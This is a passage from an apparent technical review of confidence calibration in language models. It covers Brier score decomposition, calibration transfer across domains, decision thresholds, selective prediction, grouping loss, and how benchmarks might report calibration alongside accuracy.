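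The balanced labels may explain much of this. In the source data, only about 9% of drug-response measurements are significant, and 9.7% of the gene and cell-line pairs are dependencies. Low probabilities would be reasonable from a model whose estimates reflect these base rates and which has no information that the benchmark is balanced. Opus 5's results fit this explanation: its calibration error, measured without bins, was 0.33 for drug responses and 0.31 for gene dependency, but only 0.08 for genetics, where the source catalog consists mostly of positive findings. Telling the models to assume a prior of 0.5 improved calibration only modestly and hurt discrimination, so the base rate is probably not the whole explanation.

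### Training on proper scores

Igoe and colleagues then trained three copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained two with reinforcement learning on the Brier score, one to state its probability directly and the other to reason first. As in the forecasting experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the reward needs no term for correctness. They trained the third, a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text, on the log score. The table gives averages over the three domains.

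| Model | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Brier after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct | 0.661 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.704 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Trained, direct | 0.773 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
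| Trained, reasoning | 0.733 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Trained classifier | 0.820 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Training improved both calibration and resolution. The reliability term was 0.102 lower for the classifier than for the direct version of Qwen3, and resolution was 0.054 higher, so about two-thirds of the improvement in the Brier score came from better calibration.

Platt scaling achieved most of that calibration gain without training the model. Igoe and colleagues fitted it on half of each domain's test questions and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. AUROC changed by at most 0.003. The gap between Opus 5 and the classifier shrank from 0.100 to 0.029, and the rescaled Opus 5 scored slightly better than the trained model that reasons first. The classifier's remaining lead came mainly from better discrimination. However, Platt scaling requires known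 results from the same domain, which a new field may not have.

Some hidden test results, including 53% of those in genetics, also appeared as evidence in training questions. Removing these results changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

A model can reach a good final forecast even if its updates are the wrong size. Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence one result at a time and compared each change in the model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. A ratio of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower ratio means the model overreacts. The ratio was 0.13 for the direct version of Qwen3, whose updates were about eight times too large, and 0.89 after reinforcement learning. The classifier had a lower Brier score, but its ratio was only 0.41.

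The classifier's forecasts also helped choose experiments. Choosing the experiment expected to most reduce the classifier's uncertainty yielded 0.155 bits of information from the first result, compared with at most 0.062 bits when a language model simply named an experiment. The two approaches differ in selection method as well as forecasts, so this comparison doesn't show how much calibration contributed.

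### Leaving one domain out of training

To test transfer, Igoe and colleagues trained three more classifiers, each on two domains, and tested each on the third. This table gives the terms for the direct version of Qwen3, the classifier not trained on the domain, and the classifier trained on all three domains, in that order.

| Domain left out | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
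| Drug responses | 0.128 → 0.021 → 0.004 | 0.015 → 0.018 → 0.047 | 0.363 → 0.254 → 0.206 |
| Gene dependency | 0.085 → 0.035 → 0.008 | 0.049 → 0.049 → 0.086 | 0.286 → 0.234 → 0.171 |
| Genetics | 0.116 → 0.055 → 0.011 | 0.012 → 0.005 → 0.105 | 0.351 → 0.299 → 0.154 |

The share of the full improvement that survived was, with 95% intervals:

| Domain left out | Reliability gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
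|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 86.2% (82.5 to 89.7) | 9.8% (−4.6 to 22.9) |
| Gene dependency | 64.3% (58.6 to 71.3) | 0.4% (−16.0 to 15.0) |
| Genetics | 58.1% (42.1 to 70.5) | −7.1% (−11.8 to −2.8) |

Igoe and colleagues conclude that calibration transfers but discrimination does not. The evidence on discrimination is strong, since none of the three classifiers clearly gained resolution in the domain it hadn't seen, and in genetics resolution fell. Calibration transferred only in part. In genetics, the remaining reliability term was ten times the resolution, and the Brier score of 0.299 was clearly worse than the constant forecast's 0.25. The classifier scored better than 0.25 only in gene dependency.

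### Why a probability scale can carry over

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 to half of a set of hypotheses and 0.2 to the other half, and experiments support 40% of the first half and 60% of the second. Multiplying all the odds by 6 turns 0.1 into 0.4 and 0.2 into 0.6. The reliability term falls from 0.125 to 0, and resolution stays at 0.01. The correction requires no knowledge of biology, and it would work in any domain where the model's odds are too low by the same factor.

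The EDB-Bio classifiers have a new output layer, so they didn't simply shift Qwen3's old forecasts. But they could have learned something just as general, such as that forecasts should average about 0.5 and that the evidence rarely justifies near-certainty.

Ranking hypotheses depends more on the subject. In genetics, the classifier trained on all three domains gave the true outcome an average probability of 0.729 before it saw any evidence, and 16 results added only 0.050. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability to variants that people tend to inherit together, because an association in the training data can reveal a similar one in the test. A classifier can't learn those associations from drug and gene-dependency data. In gene dependency, the same classifier started near 0.5 and gained 0.181 from the evidence, so the classifier that hadn't seen this domain mainly lacked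 the ability to interpret its evidence.

#### How much matched base rates could explain

The shared 50% rate could account for all of the calibration transfer. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a reliability term of zero in every domain, so by this measure it would keep slightly more than 100% of the gain while using no information about the individual questions. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced labels may explain the result. A stronger test would hold out a domain with a different rate.

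With a different rate, the same correction could make calibration worse. If the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 in the example were already right in a new domain, multiplying the odds by 6 would raise the reliability term from 0 to 0.125. Someone who knows the new rate can correct for it with Bayes' rule, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) explains. If the rate falls from 50% to 10%, they should divide the odds by 9. This method assumes that true and false hypotheses look the same as before and only their proportions have changed, which is unlikely when the subject changes.

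Recalibration fitted on one dataset can also work on another if confidence is wrong in the same direction on both. Under that condition, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that Platt scaling fitted on a different dataset sometimes worked better than scaling fitted on the test dataset's own domain. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), by contrast, standard recalibration methods fitted on other data made ECE worse on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

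### When discrimination carries over too

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found improvements in both components on new subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to state a confidence with each answer. They built the training targets in three steps:

1. Measure the agreement among ten sampled answers to each question.
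2. Look up how often the most common answer is right at that level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, agreement of 8 in 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
3. Add a little random noise to that accuracy, and train the model to give the most common answer with the result as its confidence.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. The table shows results on three tests not used in training, before and after fine-tuning. These tests cover common misconceptions, medicine and law.

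| New test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 8% → 19% |
| MetaMedQA | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 10% → 13% |
| LegalBench | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 1% → 7% |

The last column is resolution divided by uncertainty under the log score, estimated from bins. Binning may exaggerate the rise because the original model gave only a few distinct confidences, but AUROC, which doesn't use bins, also rose.

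Across the new tests, AUROC rose by 0.05 on average (95% interval 0.02 to 0.07) and ECE fell by 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06). On the trained subjects, AUROC rose by 0.17 and ECE fell by 0.57. A larger share of the discrimination gain than of the calibration gain therefore carried over, which is the reverse of the EDB-Bio result. The comparison is rough because ECE started lower on the new tests and had less room to fall.

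The training targets are a likely reason for the difference. A model's answers vary more when it is unsure, whatever the subject, so a model that learns to report this variation can use it on new questions. The EDB-Bio targets were experimental results. Training on them teaches a model which hypotheses hold up in one domain, but gives it no signal of uncertainty that applies across subjects.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models on raw agreement, without converting it to accuracy. On the trained subjects, AUROC was about the same as with the conversion, but ECE was 0.27 higher. The models therefore got their discrimination from agreement and much of their calibration from the conversion.

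That conversion depends on how hard the questions are. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, so the original model was right on only 21% to 49% of test questions from the trained subjects, compared with 58% to 81% on the new tests. A model that has learned to lower its confidence on hard questions may lower it too much on easy ones. This could explain why ECE rose on TruthfulQA, where the model was right most often. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE also rose there, from 0.08 to 0.18, although it fell sharply in medicine and law.

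The new subjects were also more familiar than those in EDB-Bio. MMLU-Pro already contains questions about health and law, whereas EDB-Bio left out a whole type of experiment. Varied training seems to matter too. When GPT-4.1 mini trained only on school mathematics, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.75 to 0.71. Adding a second task, in which the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, raised AUROC on the three new tests by a further 0.03 and lowered ECE by 0.04.

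Other experiments also show that discrimination can transfer without calibration. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model with a Brier reward on factual questions and tested it on school mathematics. Its AUROC was 0.669, compared with 0.538 for the original model, but its ECE was 0.333, slightly worse than the original model's 0.322. A second model, trained to match a target based on the variation among its answers, had almost the same AUROC and an ECE of only 0.032.

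Results also vary for methods that read a model's internal activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable calibration gain when such a method moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), however, confidence learned on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained a probe on French questions and tested it in other languages. The probe's AUROC fell fairly steadily as the languages became more distant from French, while its calibration stayed stable in some cases and worsened sharply in others.

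## What each component is worth to someone relying on the model

Someone who uses a model's answers has to decide which to act on and which to check first. Calibration and discrimination help with different parts of that decision, so an improvement in either may help some users a great deal and others not at all.

### When to act on an answer

Suppose that acting on a right answer gains *b*, acting on a wrong one costs *c*, and doing nothing has a value of zero. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected value of acting is

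pb − (1 − p)c

which is positive when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If a wrong answer loses twice as much as a right one gains, the user should act only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above 2/3. The same reasoning covers a user who can pay for a review that always finds the truth. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets the loss from accepting a wrong answer at 1. The average loss from accepting an answer unreviewed is then 1 − p, so if the review costs 0.10, the user should accept answers with p of at least 0.90.

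The rule requires the true probability, but the user has only the model's confidence. In the earlier worked example, the model was right on 80% of one group of 50 answers and 40% of another 50. The table shows the total value of following the rule with three sets of confidences, if each right answer gains 1.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Calibrated, 0.80 and 0.40 | Sharpened, 0.99 and 0.80 | Constant, 0.60 |
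|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Miscalibration does the most damage at a cost of 2. The sharpened model gives the weaker group a confidence of 0.80, which is above the threshold, so the user acts on 50 answers, 30 of them wrong. The user would have done better to ignore the model. Calibrated confidence prevents this on average, because the rule then makes the better choice within each group.

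The constant confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so it leads to the same decision for every answer. With a penalty of 2, the user acts on no answers and misses the 20 points available from the stronger group. With a penalty of 0.5, the lack of resolution does no harm because acting on every answer is the best policy anyway.

Miscalibration also does no harm if it leaves every answer on the right side of the threshold. The confidences in the original example, 0.9 and 0.5, were both 0.1 too high, but at a cost of 2 they lead to the same decisions as the calibrated ones.

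Let b and c add up to 1, so that a user with threshold *t* loses *t* by acting on a wrong answer and 1 − *t* by passing up a right one. The Brier score is twice the average loss across users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If an answer with confidence *p* is right, users with thresholds above *p* pass it up, and the average loss is (1 − *p*)² ÷ 2. If it is wrong, users with thresholds below *p* act on it, and the average loss is *p*² ÷ 2. Because the score is an average, a model with a better Brier score can still be worse for a user with a particular threshold.

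A fixed threshold can also turn a tiny change in confidence into a large change in behavior. Dey and colleagues adapted a recalibration curve to harder mathematics problems and applied it to a Qwen model's answers, with a review cost of 0.10 and therefore an acceptance threshold of 0.90. The highest confidence fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73.0% to zero. The accepted answers must all have had confidences between 0.90 and 0.900015. If about 90% of them were right, accepting them would cost almost the same as reviewing them, so the change would greatly increase the reviewers' workload with little effect on the total cost.

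Users with labeled data can skip the formula and pick the cutoff that would have given them the lowest loss on that data. Dey and colleagues found that in 23 of 24 settings, cutoffs fitted directly to the original score had a lower average loss than cutoffs that relied on their recalibrated score.

### Choosing which answers to check

A reviewer who can check only a tenth of the answers needs to know which are most likely to be wrong, not how likely. In the worked example, the ten least confident answers contain six errors on average, compared with four in a random ten. This is true whether the weaker group's confidence is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.8, as long as the stronger group's is higher.

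Selective prediction applies this idea to a model that may decline to answer. The model's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence cutoff for answering traces a risk–coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve is better. The area depends on accuracy and on how the answers are ranked by confidence, but not on the confidence values themselves.

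Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, using a Qwen2.5 7B model that they had trained with RLVR on HotpotQA. They wanted the answers they accepted on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to be at least 75% accurate. No confidence cutoff achieved this. Even answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 were right only 66.6% of the time on the validation questions. They then fitted a temperature of about 47.9 to the log-odds of the stated confidence, which narrowed the range of confidences from 0.5–1.0 to about 0.50–0.62. The order of the answers stayed the same, so the risk–coverage curve did too, and accuracy at the highest cutoff was still 66.6%.

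The temperature is extreme partly because of the number substituted for a confidence of exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds. The top value after scaling was 0.62, which implies that the substitute was within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. A substitute further below 1 would have led to a much lower temperature.

Scaling still helps a user with a fixed threshold. Someone who requires a 75% chance of success would have accepted the answers given a confidence of 1.0 before scaling, although only two-thirds were right. After scaling, they would correctly have rejected every answer, but scaling could not identify a subset that was reliable enough to accept.

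Luo, Wu and colleagues also trained models with a reward for good ordering. Their method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), pools the responses in a training batch and ranks them by stated confidence. The reward is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, and its size depends only on the rank, increasing as the rank rises. The table compares RLSR with RLVR and with RLCR, which adds a squared-error penalty, on HotpotQA questions.

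| Training reward | ECE | Area under risk–coverage curve | Accuracy of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| RLCR | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% |

The best calibrated model was not the best at choosing which questions to answer, and differences in accuracy don't explain this. On questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.37 higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but RLCR's was only 0.06 higher.

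RLSR's poor calibration probably comes from its reward, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If a response is more likely right than wrong, giving it the highest rank earns the most reward on average, so the reward encourages overconfidence.

On the MedQA test questions, only RLSR met the 75% accuracy target, scoring 78.9% compared with 72.2% for RLCR. But RLSR answered just 3.0% of the 1,273 questions (about 38), and RLCR answered 1.4% (about 18). If one more of RLCR's 18 answers had been right, it would also have met the target, so the difference on HotpotQA is much stronger evidence.

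### Similar calibration, different resolution

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three confidence signals in five Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematics questions. The signals were stated confidence, expressed in five phrases mapped to numbers; agreement among ten sampled answers; and a probe that predicted that agreement from the model's activations. After recalibration, the three had nearly equal ECEs over all available test questions: 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement.

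These figures cover different questions for each signal. On the 842 questions for which all three were available, the results were:

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence and the probe were equally well calibrated, but the probe had 1.6 times the resolution. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, but its ECE on these questions was also about twice as high, so the comparison at equal ECE holds only for the pooled figures. Agreement still had the best Brier score because its gain in resolution was five times its loss in reliability, but it costs about ten times as much to run.

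The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, and their stated confidence was calibrated mainly because it stayed near that rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, confidence never exceeded 0.5 after recalibration, so a user who required a confidence of at least 2/3 would have acted on none of the answers in those nine combinations. Some of the resolution in the table may also reflect differences in difficulty between question sets, which wouldn't help a user who works with only one kind of question.

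Ghosh and colleagues also had the models decide whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass earned nothing, so the models should have answered whenever their probability of being right was above 2/3. Their stated confidence predicted even their own decisions poorly. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they gave at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet they passed in 26.8% of those cases when given the choice.

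### A threshold with little effect

A developer may use a model's confidence to decide when it should look something up. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer TriviaQA questions from memory and then judge its answers. If its confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved documents, had the model answer again and kept the answer with the higher confidence. The table shows how often the system retrieved documents and how many percentage points accuracy rose, before and after SFT.

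| Threshold | Before SFT: retrieved, gain | After SFT: retrieved, gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0%, +9.1 | 1.6%, +0.8 |
| 0.7 | 29.0%, +10.2 | 57.6%, +18.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.6%, +10.6 | 83.5%, +19.7 |
| Always retrieve | 100%, +17.8 | 100%, +19.8 |

Before SFT, nearly all confidences were close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore changed the retrieval rate by less than six percentage points, and the developer could get most of the available gain only by retrieving documents for every question. After SFT, the same change raised the retrieval rate from 1.6% to 83.5%. A threshold of 0.7 captured 95% of the available gain with 58% of the retrievals.

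A developer could have restored much of this control without SFT. If the unrounded probabilities still differ, the developer can choose whatever cutoff sends the desired share of questions to retrieval, even 0.9999. SFT also made retrieval slightly more efficient. Each percentage point of retrieval gained 0.43 points after SFT (at a retrieval rate of 19.4%), compared with 0.37 before (at 21.5%). Better calibration alone doesn't explain that difference, because SFT also raised AUROC on these questions.

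### Errors hidden behind good calibration

A model that is calibrated on average can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. Dey and colleagues give the example of a model that states a confidence of 0.8 on every answer and is right 80% of the time, but all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero. If it had stated 0.9 instead, recalibrating it to 0.8 would have lowered its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is grouping loss, the part due to differences in accuracy between answers with the same confidence.

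A user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 2 from a wrong one would gain 80 − 40 = 40 by acting on 100 such answers. Knowing to avoid the unit conversions would raise that gain to 80, an improvement that recalibration can't provide.

Differences of this kind are common. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for them in 12 base models on four benchmarks, without deciding in advance which kinds of question to compare. They trained a small network to place questions near each other if the model's confidence was wrong in the same direction on both. They then averaged the gap between outcome and confidence over neighboring questions to find regions where the model was overconfident or underconfident. They identified these regions using training questions and measured calibration on separate test questions.

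In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, calibration error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than on the whole test. These regions contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, calibration error varied more in larger models. One of the four benchmarks asked models to predict which of two responses people preferred, so not all the results concern factual accuracy.

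Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration in these tests but often made it worse on questions where the model was already well calibrated. A correction based on both the question and the model's confidence improved calibration where the model was overconfident and where it was underconfident, without this side effect.

#### Grouping loss in language models

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure grouping loss in language models, in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, using models that are now old. They asked the models for people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. On birth years, Mistral 7B looked well calibrated overall when they measured confidence by consistency among samples. It was reasonably well calibrated for American and French people, but very badly calibrated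 for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Across the three kinds of question, the models tended to be more overconfident about obscure subjects than well-known ones.

Chen and colleagues then compared ordinary isotonic regression with a version that fits a separate curve to each of eight groups of questions. A decision tree forms the groups from the model's internal representation of each question. The table shows the Brier score and then a lower bound on the grouping loss for the composer questions. (The published figures add the squared errors for both outcomes, so they are twice as large.)

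| Model and confidence | No recalibration | One curve | One curve per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, stated | 0.642, 0.048 | 0.171, 0.046 | 0.133, 0.004 |
| LLaMA 7B, consistency | 0.293, 0.023 | 0.170, 0.044 | 0.135, 0.005 |

A single curve greatly improved the Brier score, but it left Mistral's grouping loss almost unchanged and nearly doubled LLaMA's. Grouping loss can increase because isotonic regression merges groups. Separate curves removed most of the grouping loss. The lower bound on that loss also comes from a decision tree, so the method may look especially good by that measure, but the Brier scores show that it helped. The benefit was much smaller on the other questions. For example, separate curves barely changed the Brier score for Mistral's consistency scores on birth years.

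Some of the missing information is available inside the model. Dey and colleagues trained predictors on the activations and answer probabilities of four models and tested them on BoolQ. Using these predictions directly gave Brier scores 0.012 to 0.017 lower than compressing them into an increasing function of the model's original confidence. Users who see only a recalibrated version of that confidence lose this improvement.

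### How a model's confidence affects people's own

People who see a model's confidence may also adjust their confidence in their own judgments. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 novices who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. They took a final test without feedback or the AI.

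The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and about 94% of its predictions were right. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted category. The table gives the reliability term for the AI's display and for the participants' own judgments.

| Display | AI | Participants before | Participants after |
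|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | No clear change |
| Category only | None shown | 0.067 | No clear change |

Only the group that saw the miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Participants in all three groups initially gave probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. A calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time must be nearly certain in most cases, so its display gave participants no reason to be more cautious. The original, miscalibrated display showed a level of certainty that better suited the participants' ability.

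Participants who saw the original probabilities didn't clearly improve more than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells. Their resolution rose by 0.010, but the 95% interval for the difference from the category-only group ran from −0.003 to 0.014. They seem to have become more cautious in general, without learning which cells were hard to judge.

The experiment tested people's judgment without the AI, within a single session, so it doesn't show that people make better decisions when an AI misstates its confidence. Someone using the AI's probability to decide whether to act still needs it to be calibrated. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labeling any version adjusted for teaching.

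### Reporting calibration beside accuracy

Most benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong, so measuring calibration only requires adding a confidence score for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine model reports they reviewed. They argue that every benchmark result should include a calibration score, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw, like leaving out basic training settings.

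Benchmark scoring can work against calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". This makes both c and the threshold 0 in the decision rule. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions scores 20 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who optimize for the benchmark will train their models to guess.

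A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. The benchmark's instructions to the model would need to include the penalty. The score would then reward both calibration and discrimination, but only at the chosen threshold, so the separate measures would still be needed.

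Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores the confidence values. That is right for someone applying a fixed threshold, but not for someone choosing which answers to check. An ECE column alone would also reward a model for giving every answer the same confidence. A report that serves both kinds of user would contain:

- Accuracy and the method of grading.
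- The source of the confidence, the exact prompt, and the share of answers with no usable confidence.
- The Brier score and its three terms, with intervals and the method used to estimate them.
- AUROC, and accuracy among the most confident 10%, 25% and 50% of answers.
- The same results for each subject or type of question, since averages can hide opposite errors.
- The value of following the decision rule at a few stated costs, compared with acting on every answer and on none.

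Such a report is practical today for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code. It is harder for long responses because they may be partly right, and researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that this difficulty is no reason to delay reporting on the tasks where the measures already work.
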